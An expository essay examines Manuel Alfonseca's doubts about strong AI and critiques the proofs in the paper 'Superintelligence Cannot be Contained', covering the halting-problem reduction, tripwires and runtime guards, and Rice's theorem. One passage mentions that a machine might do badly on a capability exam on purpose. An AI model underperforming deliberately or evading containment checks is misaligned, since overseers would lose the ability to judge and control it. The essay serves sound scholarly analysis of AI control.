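# Manuel Alfonseca's doubts about strong AI and the paper "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained"

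## Why Manuel Alfonseca doubts strong AI

Manuel Alfonseca, born in Madrid in 1946, is a Spanish engineer, computer scientist and science writer. He holds a doctorate in telecommunication engineering, worked at IBM, taught computer languages and systems as a full professor, and is now an honorary professor at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid. Since January 2014 he has written a popular science blog, posting most weeks, in Spanish as *Divulciencia* and in English as *Populscience*. He also writes science fiction, and at least three of his novels include intelligent robots or software minds.

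For more than a decade Alfonseca has argued that strong AI, meaning a machine with a mind, does not exist and may never exist. Yet he is also the first author of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (preprint 2016, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* 2021), which argues that nobody could be certain of keeping a superintelligent machine from doing harm. He seems to have little reason to prove theorems about containing a machine he doubts anyone will ever build.

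### Strong, weak and super

Alfonseca takes the distinction between strong and weak AI from the American philosopher John Searle. *Weak AI* covers programs that perform tasks people associate with intelligence, without any claim that they understand anything. *Strong AI* is a machine that has a mind and understands, rather than only behaving as if it did. Alfonseca (2014), in *¿Basta la prueba de Turing para definir la “inteligencia artificial”?* (roughly, "Is the Turing test enough to define AI?"), adds that a strong AI would also know whether it understands. By these definitions, a machine that convinced every human examiner in conversation that it was human would have shown only weak AI.

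He is not always strict about this. In his post *Natural and artificial intelligence* (2026) he describes strong AI only as "the real kind", and in *Is research on LLM AI slowing down?* (2024) he treats it as another name for general AI. But general AI is defined by how many things a machine can do. In *Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2018), López de Mántaras keeps the strong/weak distinction separate from the general/specific one, which seems right, since a machine might conceivably do everything a person does without having a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defines *superintelligence* by performance, as a hypothetical agent that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

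### The Chinese room

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation. In Alfonseca's wording of the test, a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for human as easily as one person can deceive another. In 2014, 33 per cent of the people who chatted for five minutes with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, took it for a human. Alfonseca wrote his article that summer. He later noted in *The Turing test* (2017) that the disguise may have helped, because people expect less of a foreign teenager than of an adult compatriot.

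Alfonseca's main objection to the test is an argument that Searle published in 1980, before the chatbot appeared. Suppose a computer in a closed room exchanges written messages in Chinese with a Chinese woman, so well that she takes it for a Chinese speaker. Searle then takes the computer's place. He knows no Chinese, but he has a listing of the program. When a message arrives, he follows the listing and writes the signs the computer would have written. He is far slower, but the woman gets the same answers and still believes she is writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle has understood none of the messages. Since the computer did nothing that Searle did not also do, its success gives no reason to credit it with understanding either.

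Alfonseca also stresses, in particular, that Searle *knows* he does not understand Chinese, while the computer presumably does not know even that. So he requires a machine to understand what it writes and be aware of its situation, as well as pass the Turing test.

Searle's argument seriously weakens the inference from fluent output to understanding, but it proves less than people sometimes want it to. The standard reply, which Searle discussed in the original paper, is that the man is only one component, and that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, listing and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the listing and still understand no Chinese, and philosophers have argued about that answer ever since. Alfonseca discusses neither the reply nor Searle's answer in his 2014 article or his 2017 post. If Searle is right, running a program is not enough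 for understanding, but a machine might still understand because of some other property it has.

In 2014, Alfonseca concluded that nobody knows whether consciousness can be programmed or what understanding a text consists of. Until somebody answers these questions, if anybody can, he thinks it is useless to announce that real AI is coming soon.

### Forecasts that came late

Alfonseca most often argues from history. In 1956 the participants in the Dartmouth College summer school, which gave artificial intelligence its name, predicted that within ten years programs would beat the world chess champion and translate between human languages. Neither happened in that time, and many researchers left the field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could not compute even "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), and work on those networks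 stalled too. Expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, came next, along with a Japanese government project that aimed to build machines that could think and converse, again within ten years. "Always in ten years", Alfonseca (2020) remarks in *Artificial intelligence advances*. The project ended in failure in the early 1990s.

His favourite example of missed predictions is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to Alfonseca, Kurzweil predicted in a 1990 book that strong AI would arrive by 2000, changed the date to 2010 in a 1999 book, and changed it to 2029 between 2009 and 2014. Kurzweil says he settled on 2029 in the 1999 book and has kept to it since. Alfonseca's count is therefore open to challenge, but the wider pattern of missed dates does not depend on it.

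By Alfonseca's own reckoning, a computer beat the chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted, and by 2024 he was calling translation between the most widely used languages almost perfect, sixty years late. Since both forecasts did come true, their lateness is a very good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for strong AI, but it does little to support the view that strong AI will never arrive.

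One of his examples now counts against his argument. In March 2021 Josu Bilbao, of the Spanish research centre Ikerlan, predicted that AI would make intelligent dialogue with machines possible within three years. In *Conscience, Self-conscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alfonseca compared this with sixty years of over-optimistic predictions and consulted an unnamed language-processing expert. The expert replied that machines could already handle narrow domains such as home automation, but that it was too optimistic to expect a philosophical conversation with a partner who understands, "rather than generating texts from a language model". ChatGPT, which appeared twenty months after Bilbao's forecast, generates texts from a language model, and people hold philosophical conversations with it. Whether Bilbao was right depends on whether intelligent dialogue requires the machine to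 understand what is said.

The October 2024 post has held up even less well. In it, Alfonseca saw signs that the language-model bubble was deflating: a study in *Nature* that found newer models less reliable than older ones, growing consumption of electricity and water, and weaker funding. The technology did not stall, though his complaint about electricity and water use was fair.

### What the machines do not know

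Alfonseca expects the forecasts to fail because earlier ones did, and also because, he holds, machines lack the knowledge of the world that people pick up from childhood. In 2014 he gave examples from translation. *Nos vemos mañana en el banco* can mean that the speakers will meet tomorrow at a bench or at a bank. *Pasaré solo este verano aquí* can mean that the speaker will spend the summer here alone, or will spend only this summer here. He argued that translating such sentences perfectly is almost impossible without an overall picture of the world, which machines do not have. Another stock example is that a stick of chalk broken in two makes two pieces of chalk, but a table sawn in two does not make two tables.

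Alfonseca finds support in Ramón López de Mántaras, who for many years directed the AI research institute of Spain's national research council. López de Mántaras had already said that machines need common-sense knowledge before general AI can be achieved. In March 2021 he went further in the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, writing that deep learning algorithms were conceptually thirty years old, that recent successes came from more data and faster hardware, and that "algorithms understand nothing". Alfonseca quoted this approvingly in May, adding that he had been saying the same on his blog for years and that most experts agreed.

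This was a respectable position in 2021, but its weakness is that it uses performance as evidence. If perfect translation requires a picture of the world, and translation has become almost perfect, then either the programs have acquired a good part of that picture from text or the task never needed it. Either way, a machine's bad translations are no longer strong evidence that it lacks common sense. López de Mántaras also believes that AI will always be different from human intelligence, however sophisticated it becomes. That may well be true, but AI could be different without being weaker.

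### Curves that flatten

Kurzweil and other transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, expect a "singularity" in which exponential growth in technology leads to strong AI, immortality and the merging of people with machines. Alfonseca (2021) replied in a June post that growth in natural systems is never exponential for long. It follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first but then slows and levels off.

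Transhumanists reply that when one technology levels off another takes over, so growth continues along a chain of logistic curves. Alfonseca plotted two such curves, linked end to end, next to an exponential. They look much alike up to about 8.5 on the horizontal axis, but at 10 the exponential has reached 3 and the chain is still below 1. At 30 the chain has reached 2 and the exponential about 1,446 million. Alfonseca concluded that matching the exponential would take an enormous number of linked curves, whereas the historian Arnold Toynbee thought that a civilisation usually masters only three or four great challenges before it fails. In Alfonseca's view, anyone who announces a singularity within a hundred years is therefore "not doing science, but dreaming".

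Alfonseca's arithmetic is correct, but his result depends on his choice to give both curves the same height, 1 unit. If each new curve were taller than the last by a fixed factor and arrived at regular intervals, the chain would follow an exponential for as long as new curves kept arriving. How long they keep arriving is a question about engineering and history, and on that question his argument depends entirely on Toynbee's three or four challenges.

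The argument also works against Kurzweil's picture of runaway growth but has very little bearing on whether machines could match a human mind. A literal singularity needs growth without limit, while strong AI needs only that the curve pass a particular level before it flattens. Knowing that a curve is logistic does not reveal how high its ceiling is, and the early part of the curve hardly constrains it.

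### Consciousness

Alfonseca gives the simplest version of his deepest objection in the 2020 article. He argues that strong AI requires consciousness, and asks how we are going to build it when we do not know what consciousness is, not even our own. He wrote that neuroscientists are a long way from defining consciousness or explaining where it comes from.

In 2021 Alfonseca used the official Spanish dictionary to define his terms more precisely. If consciousness is only the capacity to recognise one's surroundings and relate to them, then many animals and some robots have it, in a very restricted sense. Self-consciousness is knowledge of oneself as a subject, which he ties to free will and responsibility. Humans are the only beings we know for certain to have it, and he considers it an abuse of language to apply the word to a program.

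Alfonseca revealed his metaphysical views in December 2021, when he asked whether we will be able to build conscious beings. He avoided the phrase "conscious machines" because it has "materialistic connotations that I do not share". A materialist who agrees that nobody understands consciousness will tend to see it as a problem about matter that more research might solve. Someone who doubts that everything is material has an extra reason to think that no hardware will ever be conscious. Alfonseca does not offer this as a proof, and readers who do not share his starting point have no reason to adopt the conclusion.

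In the same post, Alfonseca gives an example that is awkward for the 2020 argument: we already make conscious beings, our children. He sets them aside because we did not design the process, which took evolution four billion years. That is a fair distinction, but parents do not know what consciousness is either, so it is evidently possible, at least in biology, to produce something without understanding it. People who train a neural network also do not write out its abilities one by one; they set up a process and see what it produces. Not knowing what consciousness is is a good reason not to claim to have built it, but it does not show that nobody will.

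### How strong the doubt is

Alfonseca's wording varies over the years, and it varies with what he is talking about.

| Source | His judgement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca, 2014 | Chance "practically nil", ever | Uploading a human mind to a computer |
| *The Turing test*, 2017 | Much further off than passing the test, "assuming that it is possible" | Machines that understand and are aware |
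| Alfonseca, March 2020 | "We do not know if it will be possible" | Self-aware intelligence equal or superior to ours |
| Alfonseca, June 2021 | "Will probably never be achieved" | Transhumanist hopes, strong AI among them |
| Alfonseca, November 2021 | Probably none soon, some never | Current predictions about AI |
| *Is research on LLM AI slowing down?*, 2024 | Language models do not lead there | Strong or general AI |
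| *Natural and artificial intelligence*, 2026 | Doubtful, "at least in the short term" | Strong AI |

None of these statements amounts to "impossible". Alfonseca comes closest in 2014, but there he is discussing escaping death by uploading oneself, so it is a mistake to quote that remark as his estimate for strong AI. On strong AI itself, his view ranges from "not soon" to "perhaps never", and his doubt does not grow steadily over time. In the 2020 article, he even goes straight on to consider what would follow if such machines were practicable, which leads him to the containment problem.

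The January 2026 post is a review of the epilogue to *Free Agents*, a book by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. Alfonseca writes that strong AI "doesn't yet exist" and that reaching it will take a radical change of paradigm. He takes his reasons from Mitchell. Language models fail in situations that their training data do not cover, where people and animals cope. Animals also need very little energy and data. Above all, they learn causes by acting. If event Y always follows event X, an animal can block X and see whether Y stops; a system that passively receives data cannot. Mitchell proposes building agents that act and observe the results, either as robots or as software in simulated environments. Alfonseca notes with some amusement that he had already put both kinds in his novels. He thinks this route to strong AI is worth reading about, so he has not ruled strong AI out.

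Some of this was out of date by the end of the year. AI agents now write a program, run it, look at what breaks and change it, which is intervention in Mitchell's sense, though mostly inside computers. They finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. These results are hard to describe as failure outside the training data. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. The Spanish philosopher Juan Arana (2026) goes further and thinks that nobody now seriously doubts that the attempt to build intelligent machines has succeeded. Alfonseca still doubts it, so "nobody" is too strong, but as a judgement about performance, Arana's claim is closer to the facts than Alfonseca's 2024 post.

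The odd failures that Alfonseca likes to collect do not support the performance argument either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes that AI has a different profile of abilities from ours, so even an outstanding system will sometimes fail at something obvious. Such an error does not by itself show a lack of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, enthusiasts cannot assume that a system that is brilliant at one kind of task will be competent at others.

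The Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the machine performs flawlessly, so no theorem or translation, however impressive, can count against the argument. Sceptics also can't point to a test of understanding or consciousness that machines have failed. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* attributes the current lack of a definitive answer to disagreement among researchers about the minimal conditions sufficient for consciousness, in a machine or in anything else.

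## What the containment paper assumes and proves

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a superintelligent machine by what it can compute. The definition does not mention consciousness or understanding, so disagreement about consciousness does not affect the paper's argument.

The paper has six authors. Alfonseca and Antonio Fernández Anta worked in Madrid, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, Lorenzo Coviello at the University of California San Diego, and Andrés Abeliuk at the University of Chile. They posted a first version as a preprint in July 2016 and submitted the paper to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2020. The journal published it in January 2021.

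### The definitions

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" starts from the question of how people could make sure that a machine far more capable than themselves acts in their interest, which Bostrom calls the control problem in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Some of the methods he discusses are meant to give the machine good goals. Others limit what it can do, for instance by cutting it off from the world or by setting a tripwire that shuts it down when it becomes dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the isolation works perfectly, so that human experts can test the machine safely before deciding whether to let it out. They then ask whether the experts could be certain that it was harmless. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had already answered that nobody should ever let such a machine out, but they wanted a mathematical answer.

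"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes a superintelligent machine that runs a program, R. The program takes the state of the world, D, as its input, and the machine acts on the world according to the output, R(D). R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads a symbol from an endless tape, writes a symbol, changes its internal state and moves along the tape. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine from a description of it, much as one laptop can run many different programs.

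In its introduction, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" quotes Bostrom on outdoing the best human brains, but its formal definition of superintelligence does not require this. A phone with a camera, an internet connection and an interpreter for a programming language would come close to meeting the definition if its memory were unlimited. The title therefore suggests a result about something much more exotic than the definition describes.

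"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" calls a machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that blocks every action is simple to program and prevents all harm, but it does not count as containment because it makes the machine useless. The strategy must stop every harmful program and let every harmless one run.

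### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 eventually stops, or halts, while one that prints all the whole numbers in order never does. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

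In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proved that no algorithm can do this. The usual textbook argument starts by supposing that a procedure called Halts always gives the right answer. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. Contrary then loops for ever if the result is that the program stops, and stops if the result is that it runs for ever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever Halts predicts, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

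Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* when no single algorithm answers it correctly in finite time for every input. They usually prove a question undecidable by showing that an algorithm that answered it could also be used to solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues do this for the question of whether a program will harm people.

### The proof

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" makes the generous assumption that people can write perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language, so its argument does not depend on any vagueness in the word "harm". It then splits containment into two tasks. The first is to compute Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running program R on input D will harm humans and FALSE if it will not. Doing this for every R and D is the *harming problem*. The second is to compute Control(R, D), which blocks the program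 if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE, and is trivial to write once Harm exists.

To show that Harm cannot exist, the authors construct a program with two steps. Its input is any Turing machine T together with any input I for that machine:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for some explicit routine that harms people and finishes in a finite time. The proof then runs as follows.

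1. A Turing machine has no contact with the world beyond its tape, so running T harms nobody.
2. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if it reaches its last line, and it reaches that line only if T halts on I.
3. If Harm existed, anyone could ask it about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). TRUE would mean that T halts, and FALSE would mean that T runs for ever.
4. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and every I, which is impossible. So Harm does not exist.

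"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" proves, as its Theorem 1, that the harming problem is undecidable. The proof is correct and routine by the standards of the field.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also says that a harm-checker would have to simulate R in isolation, because the check itself must not hurt anyone, and its abstract repeats the point about simulation. The proof does not depend on this claim, which is also not quite true. A checker could determine that a program without any output instructions cannot act on the world, without running the program. Theorem 1 rules out a perfect checker of any kind, including one that only reads code. If one accepts the Church–Turing thesis, the standard assumption that a Turing machine can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can, the theorem also rules out a perfect checker made up of people following a rulebook.

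### An example: Goldbach's conjecture

The strong Goldbach conjecture, which goes back to letters between Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler in 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was still unresolved in November 2026, as Tian and Yang (2026), in *A Goldbach-Type Problem for the Unitary Möbius Function*, note. The following program looks for a counterexample:

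```
T:
    n = 4
    while n is the sum of two primes:
        n = n + 2
    stop
```

T checks that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5, and so on. For each n it needs to try only the primes below n, so each check takes a finite time. T halts if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and otherwise runs for ever. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so T would run at least that far, but nobody knows whether it would ever halt.

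With T inside it, HaltHarm harms people if Goldbach's conjecture is false and is harmless if the conjecture is true. A perfect harm-checker would have to return TRUE or FALSE in finite time, and so would settle a question that has been open for 284 years. It would do the same for any other conjecture whose counterexamples a computer could recognise.

The example illustrates how much a perfect checker would have to know, but it does not prove that the checker is impossible. If somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, we will know that this program is harmless. In the strict sense, a single case is always decidable, because either a program that always prints TRUE or one that always prints FALSE gives the right answer about T, although nobody can yet tell which.

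The impossibility appears only when one algorithm has to cover every case. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about the halting problem, where nobody can predict the outcome for every program but prediction may still be possible for some. A checker can avoid all mistakes if it may sometimes answer "don't know". It would have to leave infinitely many cases open, because a table of answers could fill any finite number of gaps.

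### Where superintelligence comes in

Theorem 1 does not require an intelligent machine. It concerns arbitrary programs, and HaltHarm only runs another program and then does one harmful thing. The proof also depends little on harm. If HarmHumans() were replaced with an instruction to print a full stop, the same argument would show that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will reach that instruction.

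"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" introduces superintelligence through Assumption 2. Because the program R and the state of the world D are both arbitrarily complex, the paper assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine and that D includes every input such a machine can run. It also assumes that the language of R contains at least one operation HarmHumans(). From this it concludes, in Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

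If the task is to control every possible program, the corollary follows from Theorem 1 alone. Assumption 2 matters when the task is to control one particular machine. The program R is then fixed, and the question is which situations D will lead it to do harm. Fixing the program often makes such questions much easier. For example, a simple thermostat has so few possible states that an engineer can check them all. But fixing the program doesn't help with a universal machine, because the machine can receive any other program as part of its input. Sorting all of its inputs into harmful and harmless is therefore as hard as sorting all programs. HaltHarm is an example, since it is a single fixed program and only its input (T, I) varies.

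The step to Corollary 3 has a gap. Suppose that R simulates any Turing machine it receives and then rings a bell, and that it never calls HarmHumans(), although its language contains that operation. This R satisfies Assumption 2 as written, yet it is harmless on every input, so a checker that always returns FALSE is always right about it. The result for one fixed machine requires a stronger assumption, that R will carry out harmful instructions when they appear in its input. Without that assumption, it still follows that no single checker works for all superintelligent machines, provided that at least one of them would carry out such instructions. The title suggests that no superintelligence can be contained, but the paper does not prove this.

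The corollary also assumes that Control must approve or block the whole run before it begins. A guard that watched HaltHarm as it ran could let T run and step in only if the program reached its last line, which would prevent the harm without predicting whether T halts. Bostrom's tripwires work this way, and they are easy to set here because the harmful step is labeled. A real machine's actions have no such labels, and an ordinary-looking message might do its damage weeks later, so a real guard would still have to predict consequences. But that difficulty comes from the complexity of the world, and Theorem 1 does not establish it.

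### Two abstracts

The central claim of "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" differs by two words between the 2016 preprint and the 2021 journal version. The preprint states that "such containment" is in principle impossible, and that the simulations it requires are theoretically and practically "infeasible". The journal version changes "such containment" to "total containment" and "infeasible" to "impossible".

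"Total" is an improvement, since the proof concerns only control that is right every time. "Impossible" is also the better word for the theoretical part, because "infeasible" usually describes something that could be done but would take too many resources. But the sentence also covers practice, where the new wording is too strong. A result about all programs cannot show that containing a particular machine is practically impossible, and "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" allows for containment with a small rate of error.

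### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper's second result is that no general test can tell whether a program is superintelligent. It rests on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Alfonseca and colleagues state it as the claim that every non-trivial property of a Turing machine, meaning one that some programs have and others do not, is undecidable. They give "display superintelligence" as an example of such a property, and warn that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

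"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" states Rice's theorem too broadly. Whether a Turing machine has more than a hundred internal states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can decide it by counting. Rice's theorem applies to non-trivial properties of what a program computes, which two programs must share if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Superintelligence is not quite such a property, because it also depends on speed, and a program that needs a billion years for each answer is not superintelligent. The conclusion still holds, because the method used for HaltHarm also works here. A program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then a superintelligent program will display superintelligence only if the Turing machine halts.

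The warning that people may not notice a superintelligence goes well beyond what the theorem proves. It is also true that no algorithm can always decide whether an arbitrary program will beat the world chess champion. Yet people knew in 1997 that a computer could do it, because it had played the champion and won. Rice's theorem does not prevent people from giving a particular machine a finite exam with a time limit and marking the answers. A machine might do badly on purpose, but that is a problem of deception rather than computability.

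Rice's theorem also requires that a superintelligent program be possible, although nobody needs to have built one. If no program could be superintelligent, the property would be trivial, and a test that always answered "no" would always be right.

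## Whether the doubt and the paper conflict

In July 2016, within four days of the preprint's release, Alfonseca answered a journalist's questions about it by email. He wrote that "if [superintelligent] AI were possible", nobody could be certain of preventing it from ever harming people. Jordan Pearson quotes the reply in Motherboard's *Containing a Superintelligent AI Is Theoretically Impossible* (2016).

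This is a conditional claim ("if A, then B"), and a person can hold it while doubting A. The words "were possible" also suggest doubt, because English speakers tend to use that form for things they consider unlikely or untrue. One verb in an email from a Spanish speaker is weak evidence, but it fits what he has written elsewhere. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" is similarly cautious in its abstract, which calls superintelligence "a hypothetical agent" and refers to the "neo-fear" of it, terms people don't usually use for a danger they expect to meet.

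Pearson presents the email as a reply to the idea that tests could show, with some degree of certainty, that an AI will behave well. The email isn't really an answer to that idea, since tests can make people confident without making them completely certain.

Alfonseca does not seem to have published an explanation of how the theorem and his doubt fit together, so readers have to infer it from what he has written about each.

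### Proving a conditional

The simplest way to reconcile the two is to say that Alfonseca proved what would follow from something he does not expect to happen. Scientists often do this. For example, physicists have shown that faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, though most of them doubt such signals exist. Alfonseca told Motherboard that the proof followed "a standard methodology in theoretical computer science". That methodology does not require a forecast. He also argues conditionally in his March 2020 article.

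A sceptic might fairly object that this makes the result empty. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. So if superintelligence can never exist, it is true that nobody could contain one, but it is equally true that anyone could.

Theorem 1 does not depend on A, so it holds even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with checking source code for errors, an everyday problem that no single algorithm can solve in every case either.

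Alfonseca has also applied the theorem to machines far simpler than a superintelligence. In January 2020 he wrote on his blog that he and his co-authors had shown that nobody can ever program the First Law of Robotics into a robot. That law, invented by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The paper describes Asimov's laws as rules for "ordinary" AI, such as humanoid robots and driverless cars. Alfonseca's argument did not require a superintelligence, and he has never doubted that ordinary robots are possible.

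His claim about the First Law is too strong, though. The theorem is about judging every possible program, while a robot has to judge only its own possible actions, and a simple robot has few. The theorem also does not cover harm through inaction. But the post helps explain why somebody who doubts strong AI would want to prove such a theorem, because he thinks it has implications for robots in general.

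### Machines without minds

Another way to reconcile the two is to say that they concern different machines, since strong AI requires a mind and the machine in the paper doesn't need one. A machine that outperformed every human at everything but understood nothing would be weak AI, and it could still be a superintelligence. So Alfonseca could consistently deny that machines will ever have minds and accept that they may become superintelligent.

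This is logically sound, but it describes Alfonseca's beliefs poorly, because he doubts both. In March 2020 he expressed doubt about self-awareness and superior intelligence in one phrase, and in June 2021 he dismissed strong AI and the singularity together. In *Natural and artificial intelligence* he says strong AI is far off because current programs are not ready "to behave even like intelligent animals", which is a judgement about behaviour.

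The published quotation from Alfonseca's 2016 email does not make clear which kind of machine he meant. The square brackets around "superintelligent" show that Motherboard supplied the word. He may have written "strong AI", "such AI" or simply "AI".

If Alfonseca doubted only that machines can understand, and not what they can do, his doubt would be much less reassuring. HaltHarm, the program in the proof, has no mind but can still harm people, so certainty that no machine will ever understand anything is no evidence that machines will be safe. The doubt is reassuring about danger only if it also covers what machines can do, and that part depends on forecasts of their performance, some of which already look wrong.

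Alfonseca does not mention that the agents Kevin Mitchell proposes as a route to strong AI resemble the paper's superintelligent machine. Both would act on the world and observe the results. If Mitchell's route works, it will lead to the kind of machine that the paper is about.

### Theoretical and practical limits

In the spring of 2021 Alfonseca wrote a series of posts about the limits of mathematics, physics, biology and technology, and a distinction he makes in them supports a third reconciliation. He calls a limit *theoretical* if no future discovery will let people exceed it. He calls a limit *practical* if a problem has a solution in theory but something prevents people from reaching it, at least for now. He adds that people sometimes don't know which kind they are facing, and that in such cases it remains open whether they will overcome the limit.

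In *The limits of mathematics* (2021), Alfonseca describes the halting problem as a theoretical limitation of computing. His example of a practical limitation is perfect chess. Somebody could in principle write a program that always finds the best move, but it would need a computer as large as the universe and more time than the universe will last. So a practical limitation, in his sense, may be as permanent as a theoretical one.

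Three weeks later, in the June post, he called the limits of technology "practical, not theoretical" and said further advances might overcome them, though he still expected the transhumanists to be disappointed.

These posts suggest that the theorem and the doubt are different kinds of claim. The theorem sets a theoretical limit, so no advance in AI will ever produce a perfect harm-checker for all programs. The doubt about the singularity is a forecast about practical limits, which new inventions could prove wrong. One can therefore be certain of the theorem and unsure of the forecast. Alfonseca made the point about theoretical limits himself in January 2020, when he stressed that better technology could not remove the obstacle to programming the First Law. He does not seem to have compared the theorem with his doubt in these terms, so the full reconciliation is an inference.

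It is probably the best of the three, but it has two weaknesses. One is that his statement about technology is too broad. A perfect harm-checker would be technology, and his own theorem shows that the obstacle to it is theoretical. He had also called the halting problem a limitation "for computing technology" three weeks earlier. He presumably means that the particular things transhumanists hope for face practical limits.

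The other weakness is more serious. The June post puts strong AI among the hopes that face practical limits, but some of Alfonseca's reasons for doubting it seem theoretical. If Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding, the limit on programmed minds is theoretical, because no better program will help. The same is true if the mind is not entirely material, as Alfonseca appears to believe. Strong AI would fit better in his category of limits whose kind nobody knows, which would also match his 2014 statement that nobody knows whether consciousness can be programmed.

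### Where the tension is real

Still, "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" does not read like the work of a sceptic. In its first section, "AI has Come a Long Way", Alfonseca and his colleagues describe "continuous and surprising breakthroughs" and attribute AI's victories over the best human players at chess, checkers and *Jeopardy!* to exponential growth in processing power. They mention AI's early failure to deliver on its promise, Alfonseca's favourite subject, only in passing. They then list risks of AI, including disruption of the labour market and autonomous weapons, and call the prospect of superintelligence "an even greater risk".

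Five months after the journal published this, Alfonseca wrote on his blog that the singularity was at most material for science fiction novels. The two statements clash in tone, but they do not strictly contradict each other. The size of a risk depends on both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a million lives is worse, on average, than certainly losing a thousand. Since Alfonseca doubts strong AI without ruling it out, he can consistently rank superintelligence as a greater risk than autonomous weapons. But he would need to think the chance is more than negligible, and a reader of the June post would not guess that he does.

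In another passage, Alfonseca and colleagues write that superintelligent machines use programming languages that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as their input. They say this "seems unavoidable" if people are to program machines to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is mostly a claim about the design that purpose requires, not a forecast that superintelligence will inevitably arrive. Still, they argue that society has good reasons to want machines of this design, so they do not dismiss the whole subject as a daydream.

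The paper's six authors may not share one forecast. Iyad Rahwan submitted the preprint, and he is quoted on the result in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release from the Max Planck Society, where he and Cebrian worked. IMDEA Networks, Antonio Fernández Anta's institute in Madrid, took a more alarming tone. According to its text *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, the team showed that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible, "with the dangers that that would entail". Both organisations were publicising their own researchers, so neither text is evidence of what Alfonseca thinks.

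A co-author may have written the sentences about greater risk, and Alfonseca may have cared mainly about the proof. That would explain the difference in tone, but there is no public record of who wrote what. He is also the first author, and people who sign a paper normally accept responsibility for all of it. The fairest conclusion is that he was willing to sign a more worried account of superintelligence than he gives when he writes alone.

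### What Alfonseca has written about the paper

By 25 February 2021, the journal version had brought the paper "a lot of attention in the press", according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. This would have been a natural moment for Alfonseca to explain how the result fitted with his doubts.

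A month later he published *More scientific misrepresentations from the media* (2021), which opens with what he used to tell his students at the start of every year, that they should not believe science news in the general press because most of it is false or misunderstood. He then corrects three stories from Spanish newspapers, about the quantum origins of galaxies, the measurement of "absolute nothingness", and laboratory-grown brain tissue carrying a Neanderthal gene, but does not mention the containment paper. In May, *The limits of mathematics* explains the halting problem but does not mention the theorem he and his colleagues had just based on it. Little can be inferred from either omission, since he may have thought the coverage was fair or that his 2020 post had already covered the subject.

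The text that most directly connects the theorem to Alfonseca's doubt was generated by NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. In *A Language Model Trained with Populscience* (2026), Alfonseca describes loading his blog's nearly 550 posts into the tool, asking it for a post on no particular topic, and correcting the result by hand. Under the heading "The Myth of Strong 'AI'", the generated summary lists the impossibility of Asimov's First Law beside Searle's argument that machines manipulate signs without understanding them. It presents computability as an insurmountable barrier to the singularity.

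This argument differs from the three reconciliations and is much worse than any of them. The theorem shows that nobody can always predict whether a program will do harm, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building the program. The summary also includes the question of why a machine will "never" have common sense, although six weeks earlier Alfonseca had limited his own doubt to "at least in the short term". He left the passage in when he corrected the text, so he presumably did not find it outrageous, but it would be a mistake to quote it as his considered view.

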